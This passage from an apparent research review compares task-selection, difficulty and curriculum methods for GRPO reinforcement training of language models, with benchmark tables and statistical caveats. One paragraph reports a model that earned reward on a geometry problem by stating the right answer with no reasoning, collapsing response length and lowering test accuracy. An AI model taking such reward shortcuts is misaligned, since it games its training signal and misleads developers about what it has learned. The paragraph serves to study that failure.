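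The gains of a single checkpoint trained by another group predicted the gains of a new run better than the best signal from the starting model alone. The correlations were 0.52 for one starting model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for that signal. A developer could use the checkpoint's gains to predict which problems a new run will improve on, but not to choose which tasks to train on, because Duan did not trace gains back to individual training tasks.

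### What easy and hard tasks do to a model

Training on one problem at a time shows how each problem affects performance on other tasks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) first compared sets of easy, medium and hard problems, then trained on individual problems. To sort the problems, the starting model attempted each one in MATH eight times. Easy problems were those it solved every time, and hard problems were those it never solved. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks after GRPO training on each set.

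| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.4 | 19.7 |

Training on medium problems gave the best score, but it beat training on the full set by less than one point. The paper also defines the medium set in two ways, one of which includes the easy problems. The gap between easy and hard problems is clearer. Training on easy problems raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by almost seven points, although the original eight attempts at each of these problems would have formed a zero-variance group. The model evidently still failed some of them occasionally and learned from those failures.

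To find problems with almost no remaining variation, the researchers sampled 512 attempts at each and kept the 190 problems with the same result every time. When they trained on these, the advantages were zero, as expected from the arithmetic, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model dominated the updates.

The researchers then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on single problems, ten from each set. Before this training, the model scored 64.0 on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems. Its score ranged from 65.0 to 68.6 after training on one easy problem, from 64.6 to 72.0 after one medium problem, and from 48.0 to 71.4 after one hard problem.

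Training on three of the ten hard problems never earned a reward and changed the score by no more than about a point. On the other seven, the model went from rarely succeeding to almost always succeeding, except that it began at 43% on one, which was probably not hard. Training on four of these seven raised the score, and training on the other three lowered it. The training reward could not distinguish the helpful problems from the harmful ones, because all seven ended with a reward of at least 0.98. Item information has the same limitation, since it depends on how often the model succeeds, not on how it succeeds.

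To look for internal causes, the study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. It tracked features active on words associated with reasoning. Easy problems mostly strengthened features linked to direct calculation and short answers, while medium problems strengthened features for both calculation and multi-step reasoning. Thirty-five features grew only under training on hard problems, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium ones, but hard problems also suppressed the most existing features. These correlations fit the benchmark scores but don't show that the features caused the changes in scores.

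Difficulty can also depend on how a question is posed. The researchers rewrote the hard problems backwards, giving the answer and asking for one of the original numbers. Training on the rewritten problems gave an average of 36.9, five points more than training on the originals, although the rewriting also produced several questions from each problem.

### Skills that fade without practice

After the worst single-problem run, the model solved 80 fewer of the 500 test problems than before. Training on one task can thus damage skills that the model already had, and a selector that chooses only informative tasks gives the model little practice in those skills. It returns to a mastered task only after new attempts show that the skill has already declined.

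Practising a mastered task can prevent performance on it from declining, but the task's current score doesn't show this benefit, so Jonsdottir and Stefansson's rules include old material regardless of how informative it is. Forgetting might also explain the drop in Li and colleagues' hardest band, where the policy no longer trained on problems it usually solved. Their test scores can't confirm this because they combine easy and hard problems. A controller that schedules rehearsal on Countdown puzzles provides a more direct test.

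### Faulty tasks that look usefully difficult

Some tasks have intermediate pass rates because the question, the answer key or the checker is wrong. The coin-flip task is the extreme case. The harmful problems in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* include more ordinary cases, such as one that asks for the total cost of taking nine pills a day for 14 days. The right answer is $574, but the key gives $41, the cost for one day. A policy that omits the multiplication by 14 in half of its attempts would have a pass rate of 0.5 on this task, and GRPO would train it to skip that step every time.

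Another question asks how many rabbits and weasels are left in a forest. The answer key gives the sum, 96, but the model gave the two numbers separately, 64 and 32. In a third, the key is 18 and the model wrote 18.00, which an exact-match checker would reject.

Test developers look for such items by checking whether people who do well on the rest of the test also do well on the item. A simple discrimination index is the success rate of the strongest test takers minus that of the weakest. If 80% of the strong group and 40% of the weak group solve an item, the index is 0.4. On the pill question, the point would go to careless solvers instead of careful ones. If 5% of the strong group and 30% of the weak group answered $41, the index would be −0.25. When the index is negative, developers usually check the answer key first.

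Misfit statistics compare each answer with the prediction of the response model. For an answer y, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the squared standardized residual is

$$z^2 = \frac{(y-p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The average z² is 1 when the model's predictions are correct. If someone with a 90% chance of success fails, z² is 9, and if they succeed, it is 0.11. If half of such people fail an item, its average z² is 4.6. Developers often review items with averages above about 1.3. Because a few surprising answers can dominate this average, they also use a version that gives more weight to people whose ability is close to the item's difficulty.

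Low discrimination is also why Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive test avoided nearly all mislabelled benchmark questions. A developer could compute the same statistics for a training pool if several models had attempted every task. With one attempt from each of 35 models, the correlation between success on a task and overall ability has a standard error of about 0.17. That is precise enough to flag suspicious tasks for people to inspect, but not to delete tasks automatically.

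The training run's own results are weaker evidence of whether a task is broken, because with only eight rollouts per visit, results on a sound task would often look flat even when the model is improving at it.

These statistics also miss some faults. If the strongest models share the mistake in the answer key, the task will appear to discriminate well. Shortcuts are even harder to detect, because the recorded answer is right. On one of the study's hard geometry problems, the model earned its reward by writing the correct answer, 40, without any reasoning. Training on this problem alone cut the average response from 511 tokens to 46 over 58 steps, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65% to 48%. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before accuracy dropped, so a developer monitoring response length could have stopped the run in time.

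## What controlled comparisons of selection methods show

Most evidence for task selection comes from teams that tested their own methods, typically with one to three training runs each. The gains they measured can come from luck, tuning or extra computation as well as from better tasks. In 2026, several groups compared selection methods while keeping the model, data and training recipe fixed. They found smaller and less consistent gains, though the largest of these studies did not include the kind of selection that most method papers propose.

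### Thirteen configurations with twelve seeds each

In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 15,000 problems, split equally between mathematics, logic and science. They ran each of 13 configurations with the same 12 random seeds, so they could compare each run with a baseline run on the same seed. Every run lasted 300 steps with five rollouts per task. The final score averages 12 benchmarks and gives the three subjects equal weight.

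Training with uniform sampling raised this score by 7.76 points, from 42.01 to 49.77. The table shows what the other methods added. Selection discards some rollouts, reweighting changes how much each rollout counts, and an adaptive mixture changes how often training draws from each subject. The differences for the adaptive mixtures are relative to a fixed, equal mixture.

| Method | Rule | Difference | 95% interval |
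|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty filter | Keep groups with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| Maximum variance | Keep about half of each group, with the most varied rewards | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
| Reward per token | Keep the three most efficient responses in each group | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| Largest advantages | Keep half of the batch | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| Four reweighting methods | Change the weights of tokens or responses | −0.86 to −0.02 | All include zero |
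| Reward-gap mixture | Favor subjects with low rewards | +0.45 | −0.09 to 1.00 |
| Bandit mixture (DUMP) | Favor subjects with large advantages or few samples | +0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |
| Teacher-student mixture | Favor subjects whose rewards are changing | +0.16 | −0.61 to 0.93 |

Every interval includes zero, but the methods may still have some effect. The difficulty filter, for example, could add up to 0.8 points. For seven of the eight selection and reweighting methods, the interval rules out a gain of a full point.

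The bandit mixture came closest to a clear gain over the control, the fixed mixture, but the control scored only 49.00. The uniform baseline, which also drew equally from the three subjects, scored 49.77, and all three adaptive mixtures scored between the two.

No single method was consistently best on other models. Uniform GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 10.87 to 21.12. The difficulty filter scored 1.09 points lower, with an interval from −2.84 to 0.65. The bandit mixture, which had beaten the fixed mixture on Qwen, scored below it on Llama (19.89 versus 21.73). In three-seed runs on other Qwen2.5 models, the difficulty filter lost 0.83 points at 1.5 billion parameters and gained 1.20 at 14 billion.

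The apparent winner also depended on the benchmarks. Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version tuned to follow instructions. Across all 12 benchmarks, reward per token and the difficulty filter came first. Removing the logic benchmarks left five mathematics sets and one science set, on which selection by largest advantages and one of the reweighting methods came first. The two rankings correlated at −0.33. Nine configurations with three seeds each provide only weak evidence of a true reversal, but the results show that a team could pick a different winner by leaving out one subject.

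The selection methods in DataFlex-RL acted after the rollouts, so they could not reduce the number of rollouts generated. They also could not increase the number of mixed groups, because the platform did not replace discarded groups. The difficulty filter removed some useful mixed groups. With five rollouts per group, its limits of 0.2 and 0.8 keep only groups with two or three successes. For a task with a true pass rate of 0.5, this discards a third of the mixed groups.

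DataFlex-RL did not test selecting individual tasks before rollouts, or any item response model. Its results are therefore weak evidence about methods such as MoPPS, ARCUS and FADE. They are better evidence against the idea that dropping or reweighting rollouts by itself improves a model.

### Allocating attempts for tool-using agents

Choosing tasks before the rollouts could matter more for agents, because each attempt may involve many calls to external tools. In *Measure First, Then Allocate*, Tran, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 92,706 groups from earlier agent training runs and found that 85.2% had zero variance. They then compared several allocation methods on 1,127 tool-use tasks. Every method got 160 attempts per step for 100 steps, including any it discarded.

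Their own method, BRACE, keeps a Beta distribution over each task's pass rate, as MoPPS does, and favors tasks that will probably give a mixed group. Unlike the other methods, it starts with results from previous training runs. The table gives the percentage of 295 held-out tasks solved by Qwen3-VL models of three sizes.

| Method | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.6 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
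| Uniform GRPO | 8.9 | 11.4 | 13.2 |
| Prioritized Level Replay | 9.8 | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| Teacher-student learning | 9.7 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| DAPO | 8.3 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| VIP | 10.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| TRACE, which predicts mixed outcomes | 10.7 | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| BRACE | 12.5 | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| BRACE without earlier results | 9.2 | 12.8 | 12.2 |

DAPO, which uses compute on groups it then discards, did worse than uniform sampling at every model size. Prioritized Level Replay gained about a point at each size. Teacher-student learning and VIP left the 8-billion-parameter model worse than before training. But each score comes from a single training run, and the four evaluation seeds measure only the noise in testing, so an unlucky collapse during training would look the same as a bad method.

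The budget also doesn't count the earlier results that give BRACE its main advantage. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter model, BRACE read the results of 651,804 earlier attempts, about 40 times the 16,000 it made itself. A cap on the results per task reduced the number it used to at most 61,380, still nearly four times as many as its own attempts. Without the earlier results, BRACE beat uniform sampling on the two smaller models and lost to it on the largest. A developer who already has such records can use them without running those attempts again, but someone starting with new tasks cannot expect the same benefit.

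BRACE also assumes that attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. At a pass rate of 0.5, five independent attempts would include both successes and failures 94% of the time, but BRACE predicts 23%. Adding this assumption cut the average error in the predicted share of zero-variance groups from 0.59 to 0.06. Attempts by one fixed policy should be nearly independent, so the correlation probably reflects a problem with the estimated pass rates. The earlier results come from several model sizes, so a task that one model always solves and another never solves can appear to have a pass rate of 0.5. Mahrooghi and colleagues found the same problem in value models that can't distinguish between tasks.

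When pass rates are known, the correction does not change the ranking of tasks, yet removing it lowered scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Either scores depend heavily on the exact sampling weights, or single runs of this kind vary by several points.

### Adaptive and fixed schedules

In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) compared a fixed difficulty schedule with one that responds to the model's progress. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine two to five given numbers to reach a target. Puzzles with more numbers are harder, and the fixed schedule moves gradually from two numbers to five.

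The adaptive schedule follows the same path at a variable speed. Every 100 steps, it tests the model on 100 puzzles from each of the four levels. It speeds up if accuracy is above one set of preset thresholds and slows down if accuracy is below another. If accuracy on the two easiest levels falls below its previous best, the schedule also widens the range of levels so that the model trains again on the skills it is losing.

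| Training | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed 1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 43.2 | 47.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 26.4 | 21.6 |
| Fixed schedule | 44.5 | 41.9 | 19.2 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 11.4 |
| Adaptive schedule | 45.8 | 58.9 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 42.4 | 14.0 |

The adaptive schedule beat the fixed one on all four seeds, by 1.3 to 17.0 points. A paired 95% interval for the average gain runs from about −3 to 18 points, so four seeds are too few to establish an average improvement. The smallest gain was on seed 42, which Pant and colleagues had also used to set the thresholds.

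Plain GRPO's low average comes from two collapsed runs. On the two seeds where it did not collapse, it averaged 45.1, slightly more than the fixed schedule's 43.2. The schedules may therefore help mainly by preventing failed runs. All three methods used the same number of training rollouts, but the adaptive schedule needed extra tests. In one set of timings, it took 12.9 hours, the fixed schedule took 11.5, and plain GRPO took 10.8.

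The evidence for rehearsal is even weaker. When Pant and colleagues stopped the schedule from widening its range on seed 43, accuracy fell from 58.9 to 26.2. This fits the idea that practicing easier puzzles protects existing skills, but the result comes from one run, on a seed they chose after seeing how the controller had behaved.

In a larger comparison of fixed schedules, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) trained six models on synthetic arithmetic and logic problems, then tested them on problems that required longer reasoning than any in training. Ordering the training problems from easy to hard, from hard to easy or through gradually changing ranges of difficulty gave no consistent gain over random order for the same number of updates. For example, Llama-3.2-1B solved 28% of the longest arithmetic chains after easy-to-hard training and 27% after random-order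 training. The study did not test adaptive schedules or measure how quickly the models learned.

### A preregistered test of selection before the rollouts

The strongest evidence on choosing individual tasks comes from *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, which gave every method the same number of generated tokens. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study. At each step, their selector draws 24 candidate problems and predicts the pass rate of each from the policy's internal representation of it, without any rollouts. The policy then trains on the six with predicted pass rates closest to 0.5, plus two random ones.

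On problems from MATH, selection raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B over 54 seeds and by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B over 60 seeds. Random choice from the same 24 candidates did not help. The gains also appeared on 1,543 test problems outside the sets used in earlier evaluations. Selection added 9% to 14% to training time, and with equal training time the gains shrank to 1.0 and 0.5 points. Four other small models showed no significant gain on the same pool.

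Selection increased the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting with the default learning rate, but accuracy did not improve in all of them. It improved mainly where the policy failed more than half of the candidates. In those settings, choosing tasks with pass rates near 0.5 moved training towards easier problems.

The researchers tested this explanation with six new predictions, and five held. Four of those five were predictions of no gain, which was the more common result. The failed prediction was of a gain on Llama-3.2-1B. The most direct tests changed only the selector's target, from 0.5 to 0.25. This lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 1.0 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the benefit of selection on both.

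### Why method papers report larger gains

Papers on new selectors, including ARCUS and FADE, often report gains of one to three points, whereas DataFlex-RL found no clear gain. The results conflict partly because the studies tested different kinds of selectors. A selector that acts before the rollouts can give the policy more mixed groups per update, which DataFlex-RL's selection methods could not do. The preregistered study tested a selector that could, and still found smaller gains on fewer models than most method papers report.

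Chance can account for some of the difference. In DataFlex-RL, the interval for the difficulty filter implies that the filter's advantage over uniform sampling varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With three seeds instead of 12, the 95% interval would be about ±2.9 points, too wide to tell a typical published gain from zero. Liang and colleagues found that selection by largest advantages came first among the selection methods after three seeds but fell below uniform sampling after 12.

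At that level of noise, reliably detecting a one-point gain takes about a dozen seeds per method. Few teams have the compute to do this for large models. One plain GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model in *Prompts Live on an Arc* took 19.8 hours on eight GPUs, so 12 runs each of two methods would take about 3,800 GPU-hours. If teams mostly publish methods that came out ahead in a few runs, the published gains will be too large on average. Chance is less likely to explain FADE's gains, because its reported scores varied by at most 0.4 points between seeds.

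Small test sets add more noise. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the test grew to 500.

Matching methods by updates instead of rollouts also flatters dynamic sampling, which can take five sampling steps per update, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). If a sampler keeps attempting one task until it has both a success and a failure, the expected number of attempts is

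$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

This is 3 at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.1 and 100 at 0.01. In the preregistered study's token-matched runs, dynamic sampling scored 1.8 points below plain GRPO. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to rate image quality, found that dynamic sampling raised the correlation with reference ratings by less than 0.01. Dynamic sampling also used 1.87 times as many rollouts and took about 40% more time, so the team went back to plain GRPO. However, extra rollouts do not explain the gains reported for methods such as MoPPS and DPS, which used the same number of rollouts as uniform sampling.

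An untuned baseline can also make a selector look better. In the preregistered study, doubling the learning rate of plain GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B raised accuracy by 1.9 points, matching the selector at the original rate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, doubling the rate throughout training hurt both methods, but starting at double the rate and lowering it steadily to zero brought plain GRPO within half a point of the selector at the original rate. Under this schedule, selection added only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9.

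A change in the effective step size may also explain an odd result in *CuSearch* (2026), which trained agents to answer questions by searching. Removing zero-variance groups raised average accuracy by 5.9 points with the same number of rollouts, even though those groups had no reward gradient. Removing them may have given the remaining groups more weight in the average loss, or weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The gain could also be due to chance.

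Selection seems to speed up learning more than it raises final accuracy. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the selector's lead peaked at 2.6 points after less than a fifth of the token budget and had fallen to 0.8 by the end. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the budget cut the lead from 1.9 points to 0.5, and the interval for the smaller lead included zero. A paper that stops training early will therefore report a larger gain. This explanation overlaps with the one about tuning, because a higher learning rate also speeds up early progress. The experiments show that selection and a higher learning rate can each produce a similar head start, but they don't show how much of each published gain comes from a slow baseline.

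Longer runs give some evidence of a lasting benefit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for thousands of GPU-hours per run and fitted curves to estimate where accuracy would level off. Permanently removing problems once their pass rate reached 0.9 raised that level, as did leaving zero-variance groups out of the loss. But when the researchers removed single ingredients from their final recipe, most versions levelled off at about the same accuracy and differed mainly in how fast they reached it. Three repeated runs gave an error margin of ±0.02 for the final level, so the experiments could have missed a lasting gain of one or two percentage points.

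DataFlex-RL's main result holds on mathematics alone, the subject whose scores method papers mostly report. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the best selection or reweighting method beat uniform sampling by only 0.2 points. The difficulty filter and uniform sampling both averaged about 52.6. Averaging over three subjects therefore did not obscure a large gain in mathematics.

Unreliable difficulty estimates could make real selectors weaker than an ideal one. Chakma and colleagues estimated that if a developer labels the hard tasks in a pool twice, using 8 to 16 rollouts per task, only 63% to 73% of the tasks labeled hard in either round will be labeled hard in both. Reaching 90% would take about 242 rollouts per task. They also trained models with two rules for removing tasks, one of which discarded more than five times as much usable signal as the other. Final accuracy differed by less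 than one point, but five seeds were too few to detect a difference that small.

Pool saturation is the hardest explanation to test with the existing data. A selector should help more when most tasks give zero-variance groups, but the benefit also depends on whether the policy fails those tasks or has mastered them. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) found that about 34% of groups were mixed for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which failed every attempt at more than 60% of its tasks. Larger models had 44% to 49% mixed groups, and more of their zero-variance groups were all correct. The preregistered study found its largest gain on a model of the smallest size, where selection could replace tasks that were too hard.

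On an easier pool, with an average predicted pass rate of 0.79, selection had the opposite effect. Its effect on Qwen3-0.6B was 3.0 points worse than on the harder pool. This suggests that selection doesn't always become more useful as tasks get easier. But such a pool still contains many tasks that the policy sometimes fails, unlike the largely mastered pool in Xu and colleagues' run.

The variety of the pool may matter as well. *CircuitLens* (2026) selected problems using signals from inside the model and beat random selection by up to 2.9% on a diverse pool, but found no detectable effect on a narrow pool of olympiad problems. None of these comparisons isolated the effect of saturation, which would require varying the share of mastered tasks while keeping the model, subject matter and rollout budget the same.
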